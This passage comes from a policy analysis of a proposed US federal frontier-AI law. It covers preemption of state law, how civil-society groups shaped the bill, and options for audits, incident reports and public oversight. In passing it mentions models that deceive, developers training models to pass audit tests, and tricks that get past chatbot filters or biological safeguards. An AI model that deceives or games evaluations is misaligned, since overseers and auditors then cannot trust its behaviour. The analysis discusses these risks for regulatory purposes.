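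Someone must also decide whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one. The federal law on financial privacy lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decide whether a state's law gives consumers greater protection. If the Under Secretary had a similar power, decisions would be quicker than through a lawsuit, but an administration hostile to state AI laws could declare them all weaker. Courts could decide instead, with the state law in force until a judge rules against it. That would be slower but safer for the states, though developers would have to obey a law that might be invalid while they waited for a ruling.

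Butler suggested another version at the December panel. Congress would match the strongest state protections, and ordinary preemption would override a state rule only if it directly conflicted with the federal one. This avoids the question of which law is more protective, but it gives companies the least certainty, because courts would decide case by case which state rules still apply.

A floor would be especially useful for rules on using AI systems to help build their successors. The revised bill would add disclosure and audit duties for this practice, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The July text has no separate duty of this kind, but its ceiling would probably stop a state from requiring companies to disclose how much of their research AI agents do, if the requirement was meant to address catastrophic risk. The practice is changing fast, and Congress could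 easily choose a definition that misses the most important cases. With a floor, a state could cover those cases without waiting for Congress.

### An expiry date

The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years. A temporary freeze gives developers a single set of rules for a known period. States give up their power temporarily, and their existing laws would normally become enforceable again afterwards.

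A state that saw a new danger could still have to wait up to three years to act, which Fiefia told the December panel "is a lifetime in AI." He and 202 other state lawmakers had opposed the freeze in a June letter, warning that companies would use it to get other state measures struck down in court. The July bill would displace much less state law than the freeze, but permanently.

The federal duties in the June draft would have expired too, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is a bad design for an audit law because, on the calendar above, a three-year limit would end the whole system on 1 July 2030, six months after the first adequacy reports. A developer that disliked its auditor might only need to delay until then. Congress could instead let preemption expire while the federal duties continue. Companies that wanted a single rulebook would then have to ask Congress to renew preemption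 and show that federal oversight was working.

Federal preemption with an expiry date may also become permanent. In 1998, Congress imposed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A state that accepted a three-year freeze on AI rules could reasonably worry about the same outcome.

### Waiting for the federal duties to begin

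Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal rules by displacing each state duty only once the corresponding federal one is in operation. New York's and California's incident-reporting rules would end when the federal reporting system opened. California's framework rule would stop applying to each company when that company published a framework under the Act. Illinois could enforce its audit requirement against a company until that company's first federal audit report came out.

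States would lose no protection during the transition, and developers would still get a single national rule in the end. Developers would have to follow state laws for longer, but this would add little burden because California's duties are already in force and New York's soon will be. A company might have to prepare for an Illinois audit and a federal one in the same year, though Illinois could reduce the duplication by accepting the federal audit early.

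Delaying preemption would also change the incentives for an administration that disliked the law. Under the July text, an Under Secretary who never licensed a verifier would free the largest developers from adequacy assessments, while section 9 would still prevent the states from regulating them. If preemption were delayed, the states could regulate in the meantime, and companies that wanted a single set of rules would press the government to get the federal system running.

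Delaying the displacement of state law until a trigger is met could fail if the trigger were too easy to meet. The Under Secretary might open a website for incident reports but assign nobody to read them, or license one small IVO and declare the system ready. Tying displacement to each company's first published report, rather than to an announcement, would make this harder. But a published report can still be poor, so no trigger would guarantee that the federal audit was as good as the one it replaced.

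### Accepting compliance with a state law

The federal government could treat a developer that follows an equivalent state law as having met the federal duty. The developer would prepare one framework or one audit and send it to both governments. States would keep their laws and could improve them, and the Under Secretary would have fewer documents to check.

Workplace safety law has a similar arrangement. More than 20 states run their own federally approved programmes for private employers, and each programme must be at least as effective as the federal one. Under SB 53, California can already do the reverse for incident reports by designating a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that follows that rule then meets the state's requirement.

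A state might write a lax law to attract AI companies, and a friendly Under Secretary might approve it. A developer could then choose the weakest approved law in the country. Congress could prevent this by requiring the Under Secretary to publish a comparison of the state law with each federal duty before approving it, and by letting other states challenge the approval in court. Equivalence would also do little for developers if states kept changing their laws, because each change would require a new comparison.

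It would work best for documents that both federal and state regulators can use, such as incident reports and compliance audits. It would be less suitable for adequacy assessments, because the federal government should answer the main value questions in those once for the whole country.

### One standard with many enforcers

Congress could set the only standard and let states enforce it. Trahan's office promised something like this in June, saying state attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce the federalized rules. Developers would have one set of rules to follow. States could no longer add their own, but they could still act against a company that the Justice Department chose not to pursue.

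The July bill gives state attorneys general a version of this role, but they need federal regulations to opt in and rely on federal officials for much of their information. Congress could strengthen the role by letting each state copy the Act's duties into its own law and enforce them in its own courts. A company that broke one rule might then face fines in many states, so the law would need to deduct any fine already paid for the same violation. State judges might interpret the same words differently, which would bring back some of the patchwork of state rules.

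The main objection to combining a permanent ceiling with state enforcement is that state enforcement can't repair a weak standard. If the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks included only a description of a company's security, fifty attorneys general could confirm that the description existed but could do nothing about the security itself.

The designs work better together. Congress could limit preemption to frontier developers and to the duties the Act places on them, delay it for each company until its federal duties were working, and let states enforce those duties. It could end preemption after five years but keep the duties. Developers would get one set of rules on frameworks, audits and incidents, though later than under the July bill and without a promise that it would last. States would lose the power to go further on those subjects for a few years, which could be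 serious if a new danger appeared and Congress did nothing. A narrow exception might let a state act sooner if the Under Secretary left a written request to regulate a specific catastrophic risk unanswered for 90 days.

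## How civil-society groups shaped the bill, and their role under it

Many unions and advocacy groups objected mainly to preemption when they first saw the bill as a draft. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte's office invited comments on the draft from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the two sponsors published an opinion piece the same day asking to hear from workers, researchers, start-ups, AI companies, teachers, civil society and state leaders.

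A federal agency that proposes a rule must normally accept public comments and respond to the important ones. Members of Congress have no such duty, so anyone tracing a group's influence on the July bill must rely mostly on what the groups and sponsors chose to make public.

### Responses to the June draft

Before the draft came out, 40 organisations sent Congress a letter asking for AI legislation built around workers' rights, and two more signed later (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories, including the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, said federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (Economic Policy Institute).

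The draft Great American AI Act would set a ceiling on AI regulation. In a joint statement, AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union responded "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry.

On 18 June, more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft Great American AI Act. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the service workers' union SEIU and Common Cause among the signatories. The groups liked some of the draft, including its transparency rules for the largest developers, but thought Congress could pass those parts separately. They called the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping" (letter republished in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*).

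People who work mainly on catastrophic risk were more divided. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. He also wanted stronger whistleblower protection and a clear power to act when a developer ignores an auditor. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a House Democratic commission on AI as saying that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment.

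Some policy institutes were enthusiastic. Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* called the draft arguably the most important action Congress had ever taken on AI. Industry's views are harder to determine. The Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, labour and civil-society groups, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* also mentions opposition from some in industry. Companies can lobby in private, so they may have influenced the July text more than the public record suggests.

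### What changed in seven weeks

The table compares the July bill with the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The last column gives the closest public request from the groups and analysts described above.

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Closest public request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest developers covered | More than $50 million in revenue the previous year | Any company that has started training a frontier model | None clear |
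| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | None clear |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | None clear |
| Overseeing office | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | None clear |
| Audit reports | No duty to publish them | The developer publishes a redacted copy | None clear |
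| Emergency orders | None | The Commerce Secretary can halt a model | A legal basis for federal action, but not this power specifically |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal AI law | None | Stronger protection |
| State law | Displaced on the development of AI models | Displaced on a shorter list of subjects | Narrower preemption, or none |
| Expiry | Three years for the framework, audit and preemption rules | None | None clear |

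The July bill covers more companies than the draft did but requires a thorough examination of fewer. The draft's transparency and audit rules would not have applied to a laboratory with no revenue, whereas under the bill it must report incidents and can receive an emergency order. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a licensed verifier under the draft, and needs only a compliance auditor under the bill.

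The new deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's, so the sponsors may have copied it. The draft counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, which could cover every trick that gets past a chatbot's filters. The bill instead covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some kinds of deception by a model. This change should spare officials thousands of trivial reports, but a developer needn't report a serious hole in its biological safeguards if nobody has yet used it to cause harm.

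Moving oversight from CAISI to an Under Secretary may have removed a legal problem. CAISI relies on companies to share information voluntarily, and the draft barred any government from regulating a company with information the company had given CAISI under CAISI's new statute. A developer could have argued that this clause also protected its audit reports. The July bill has no such clause. It also makes minimum requirements for safety frameworks compulsory, while the draft only allowed them. But it does not give the Under Secretary the draft's general power to make whatever rules the transparency section needed, which Bullock had praised. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the new rulemaking authority as "narrow".

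The most useful change for outsiders was probably the publication of audits. Under the draft, verifiers would have sent their reports to CAISI, which would have published only periodic summaries of the combined findings. Those summaries could have shown that several developers had weak security without identifying them.

### How much of this the groups caused

The strongest evidence of influence concerns preemption. Unions, consumer groups and Bullock all publicly criticised it. The July bill displaced much less state law, and the sponsors said they had used the comments to narrow preemption. Because so many people made the same complaint, the change can't be credited to any single group.

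The sponsors also credited the comments with improving the audit and reporting rules, but didn't say who had suggested what. Fathom thanked the sponsors for "incorporating substantive improvements from across the field". These statements are consistent with Fathom and its allies having influenced the bill, but don't show which changes, if any, they obtained.

The emergency powers have too many possible causes to attribute to any one person or group. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic came eight days after the draft. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and Bullock cited the order as evidence that the country needed a proper statute. But the sponsors could see the problem for themselves, and the July break-in at Hugging Face gave them another reason to act. The bill's limits on other federal orders suggest that the sponsors had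 the Anthropic case in mind.

Critics wanted broader whistleblower protection, but the July bill drops the protection that was in the draft. The draft would have let an employee who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and sue if it reached no decision within 180 days. An employee who won could have got their job back and double their lost pay. Bullock objected that this protected only people who reported violations of federal law, whom state laws already protected. He wanted it to cover warnings about serious dangers that break no law. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix this and add a way to enforce auditors' recommendations, but the July bill does neither.

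Because the bill needed both sponsors, a sympathetic hearing from one sponsor's office didn't guarantee a change. Splitting up the package may explain why the whistleblower protection was lost, but it doesn't explain why the enforcement power is missing.

### Whether to trade state power for audits

ARI objected to parts of the July bill but credited the sponsors for addressing some earlier concerns and adding a way to halt a model.

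By September, ARI and its allies were asking for more. In a letter that ARI (2026) published, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could build on. They described these three measures as a minimum and thought that whistleblower protection, though not part of it, also deserved attention. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, but no labour unions.

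These groups agree on outside audits but disagree about what to give up for them.

- The signatories of the 18 June letter wanted a floor and rejected a ceiling "until Congress is ready to offer far stronger protections" than the states do, as quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026).
- Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports and enacts strong federal rules on the same subjects.
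- Fathom welcomed the July bill, ceiling included.
- Public Knowledge endorsed the July bill and then signed the September letter asking for a floor. It may simply have been willing to support an imperfect bill while pressing the Senate for a better one.

Bullock had predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if its preemption clearly covered only the three state frontier laws and later ones like them. The July bill's preemption came much closer to this limit, and he was right about some groups. But several safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, signed the September letter. The letter concerned the Senate talks and didn't mention the FRONTIER Act, so it doesn't prove that they opposed the House's compromise. Two months of further incidents had also given them reason to ask for more.

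Congress can legally pass good safety rules without taking any authority from the states, which is the argument for refusing the trade, but that doesn't mean it has the votes. Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, so the bill probably wouldn't have had a Republican sponsor without it. Bullock argues that without a deal, officials will keep improvising as they did in June, and the government won't start building the expertise it needs, which takes years.

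The case against the trade depends on what states would otherwise have done. Bullock thinks that even his preferred federal framework could become inadequate as AI improves, and that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A ceiling on state laws set in 2027 might therefore do little harm at first and a great deal by 2029. The trade is easier to accept if you expect Congress to revisit the subject every few years. But Congress has rarely regulated technology companies, so it seems safer to expect that it will legislate once and move on, which is a good reason to insist that any ceiling expire.

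Unions have less at stake in this argument than they did in June, because the July bill leaves most state employment law in place and contains none of the draft's provisions on workers.

Trahan's November revision, with its federal floor, gives the holdout groups much of what they wanted. They can't show that their pressure caused it, since the midterms had also made a Republican co-sponsor less necessary in the House. The floor also won't help them if the bill can't pass the Senate.

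### Commenting on the rules

Civil-society groups would need to stay involved after the bill passed, because the Under Secretary would decide much of what an audit involves. Anyone could comment on the proposed regulations, including those on safety frameworks and licensing verifiers.

The June draft would also have required officials to consult academics, open-source developers, businesses and public bodies. The list didn't name unions or consumer groups, but it wasn't exclusive. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives drops this requirement and relies on the ordinary comment process.

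Anyone can take part in that process, but it is easier for companies. Three sets of rules are due within 180 days. A large developer could assign a different team of lawyers and engineers to each set, while a consumer group might have one person for all three.

Developers also have an advantage after the rules are final. A developer can sue over a rule that is too strict because compliance costs it money, but a public-interest group may be unable to sue over one that is too weak because it can't show that the weakness has injured it or its members. An Under Secretary who wants to avoid losing in court therefore has more reason to worry about developers' comments than about public-interest groups' comments.

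Congress could reduce the imbalance by paying some groups to take part. California's utility regulator already compensates consumer groups for the cost of contributing substantially to its decisions. Paying only for contributions that officials used would discourage groups from sending form letters, but it would favour groups that told officials what they wanted to hear. A neutral office could make the payments instead.

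### Reporting incidents and reading audits

Members of the public could report critical safety incidents in confidence, though they would rarely know about one. But a security researcher might find stolen model weights for sale, or the owner of a hacked website might trace the attack to an AI agent. Someone who found a way around a model's biological safeguards could have reported it as a critical safety incident under the June draft, but probably couldn't under the July bill.

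The bill lets the Under Secretary ignore reports from the public. A better rule would give officials ten days to screen each report and tell the sender whether they had passed it on. If officials had done nothing, the sender could then warn the developer or a state attorney general. The rule should not require a full investigation of every report, because most would probably be complaints about ordinary chatbot errors. As the bill stands, the public may learn little even about the reports officials do review, because the annual account to Congress contains only anonymous, combined information.

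The redacted audit reports would be more useful, because outside experts could check whether an auditor had tested the right things, compare companies, and notice weaknesses that recur across reports. The bill requires transparency reports on new models to be machine-readable but doesn't require this of audit reports. The Under Secretary could prescribe a common format that lists each finding, its severity, and whether the developer had fixed it since the last report. The format would cost very little and reveal no secrets that the reports didn't already contain.

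### A right to challenge redactions

Congress could let any member of the public, not only officials, request a review of the redactions in an IVO's report. A neutral officer would read the full report in private and decide whether each redaction met the legal test. The requester would see only what the officer released, so this would protect confidential information about as well as the existing process does.

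This would let outsiders see mistakes in the auditor's reasoning, though it wouldn't uncover dangers the auditor had missed. A company that expected a challenge would also have less reason to hide an embarrassing passage under "risk-prevention mechanisms".

The officer's workload should be manageable. Eight very large developers would publish at least 16 IVO reports and eight compliance audits a year. If each report and audit drew three challenges, the officer would have 72 to decide, or six a month. Rivals might use the process to look for trade secrets, so Congress should require challengers to disclose who pays them and bar other developers from filing. Of the stronger options for public participation, this one offers the most benefit for the least risk.

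### Public-interest seats on the licensing panels

The bill doesn't specify who sits on the expert panels that advise the Under Secretary on verifiers' licences, so they could easily fill up with people who work for AI companies or hope to. A general federal law on advisory committees would probably require the panels to have a fair balance of viewpoints, but outsiders would find such a vague standard hard to enforce.

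Congress could reserve two seats on each panel for people with no financial tie to a developer or verifier. Similarly, the Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees generally include a consumer representative, and their industry representatives can't vote.

A public-interest member could ask why an applicant's plan had no way to detect a deceptive model, or why a verifier had never given a client an unfavourable report. Such questions might prevent weak audits, though they would do less to uncover a particular problem at a company. The member would need to read confidential plans, including descriptions of tests that a developer could train its models to pass, and so would have to follow the usual confidentiality rules. Two members could still publish a dissent that left out the confidential details.

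Choosing who represents the public is hard. Some nonprofits that evaluate AI models may want licences themselves. Others depend on a few wealthy donors, who may have strong views about AI or own shares in AI companies. Fathom championed the verifier model, so it might be slow to admit that a verifier was failing. The seats should therefore rotate every two or three years, and members should disclose their organisations' main funders. At least one seat should go to someone from outside AI policy, such as a public health official or an engineer who has investigated industrial accidents.

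### Paid access for independent researchers

Licensed verifiers follow plans that the Under Secretary has approved, so they may all miss a danger that nobody thought to include. Independent researchers could look for such dangers if Congress gave them access to models and some internal records. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest online platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying risks to society.

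Suppose an IVO has a 40% chance of missing a flaw, and each of three research teams has a 70% chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that everyone misses it is about 14%. The benefit would be smaller if the teams used the IVO's methods, so whoever chose the projects should favour those that use different methods.

Research access would do more than the other options to find unknown dangers, but it would also put more secrets at risk. A team testing an unprotected model might learn how to make a weapon with it. Researchers should therefore work on secure computers at the company or a government laboratory and give the company perhaps 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing. The company could ask them to remove dangerous details, but not their conclusion.

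Ten projects a year at $1 million each would cost $10 million. Eight very large developers splitting that equally would each pay $1.25 million, less than 0.04% of the minimum AI spending that puts a company in the top tier. The money should come from a levy, and a public body such as the National Science Foundation should choose the projects, because companies could favour friendly researchers. Even a public body might keep funding the same few well-known groups, so it should reserve some grants for teams that have never received one.

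### Private lawsuits

Congress could let members of the public sue developers that break the Act. The Clean Water Act, for example, lets people affected by pollution sue the polluter if the government hasn't acted within 60 days of their warning. Any fines go to the US Treasury, and successful plaintiffs can recover their legal costs. The same arrangement here would guard against an administration that refused to enforce the law.

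Lawsuits can uncover a lot because a court can order a company to hand over its records. But the plaintiff usually needs evidence of a violation before the case gets that far, and people outside the company seldom have any. Outsiders would be best placed to sue over violations that are public, such as a missing audit report.

A broader right to sue carries greater risks. A competitor could secretly fund a case to obtain a developer's records. A judge can keep the records confidential, but more people would still see them. If plaintiffs could sue over whether a safeguard was adequate, generalist judges and juries would repeat the verifiers' work at great expense, and companies might pay to settle weak cases.

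Suits over missing documents avoid most of these problems. The plaintiff would only need to show that the deadline had passed and the report was missing. They might also find it easier to prove an injury, since the Supreme Court held in 1998 that voters could sue over information they believed election law required a group to publish. More recent decisions have made such claims harder to bring, so Congress should state in the law who needs the reports and what harm they suffer without them.
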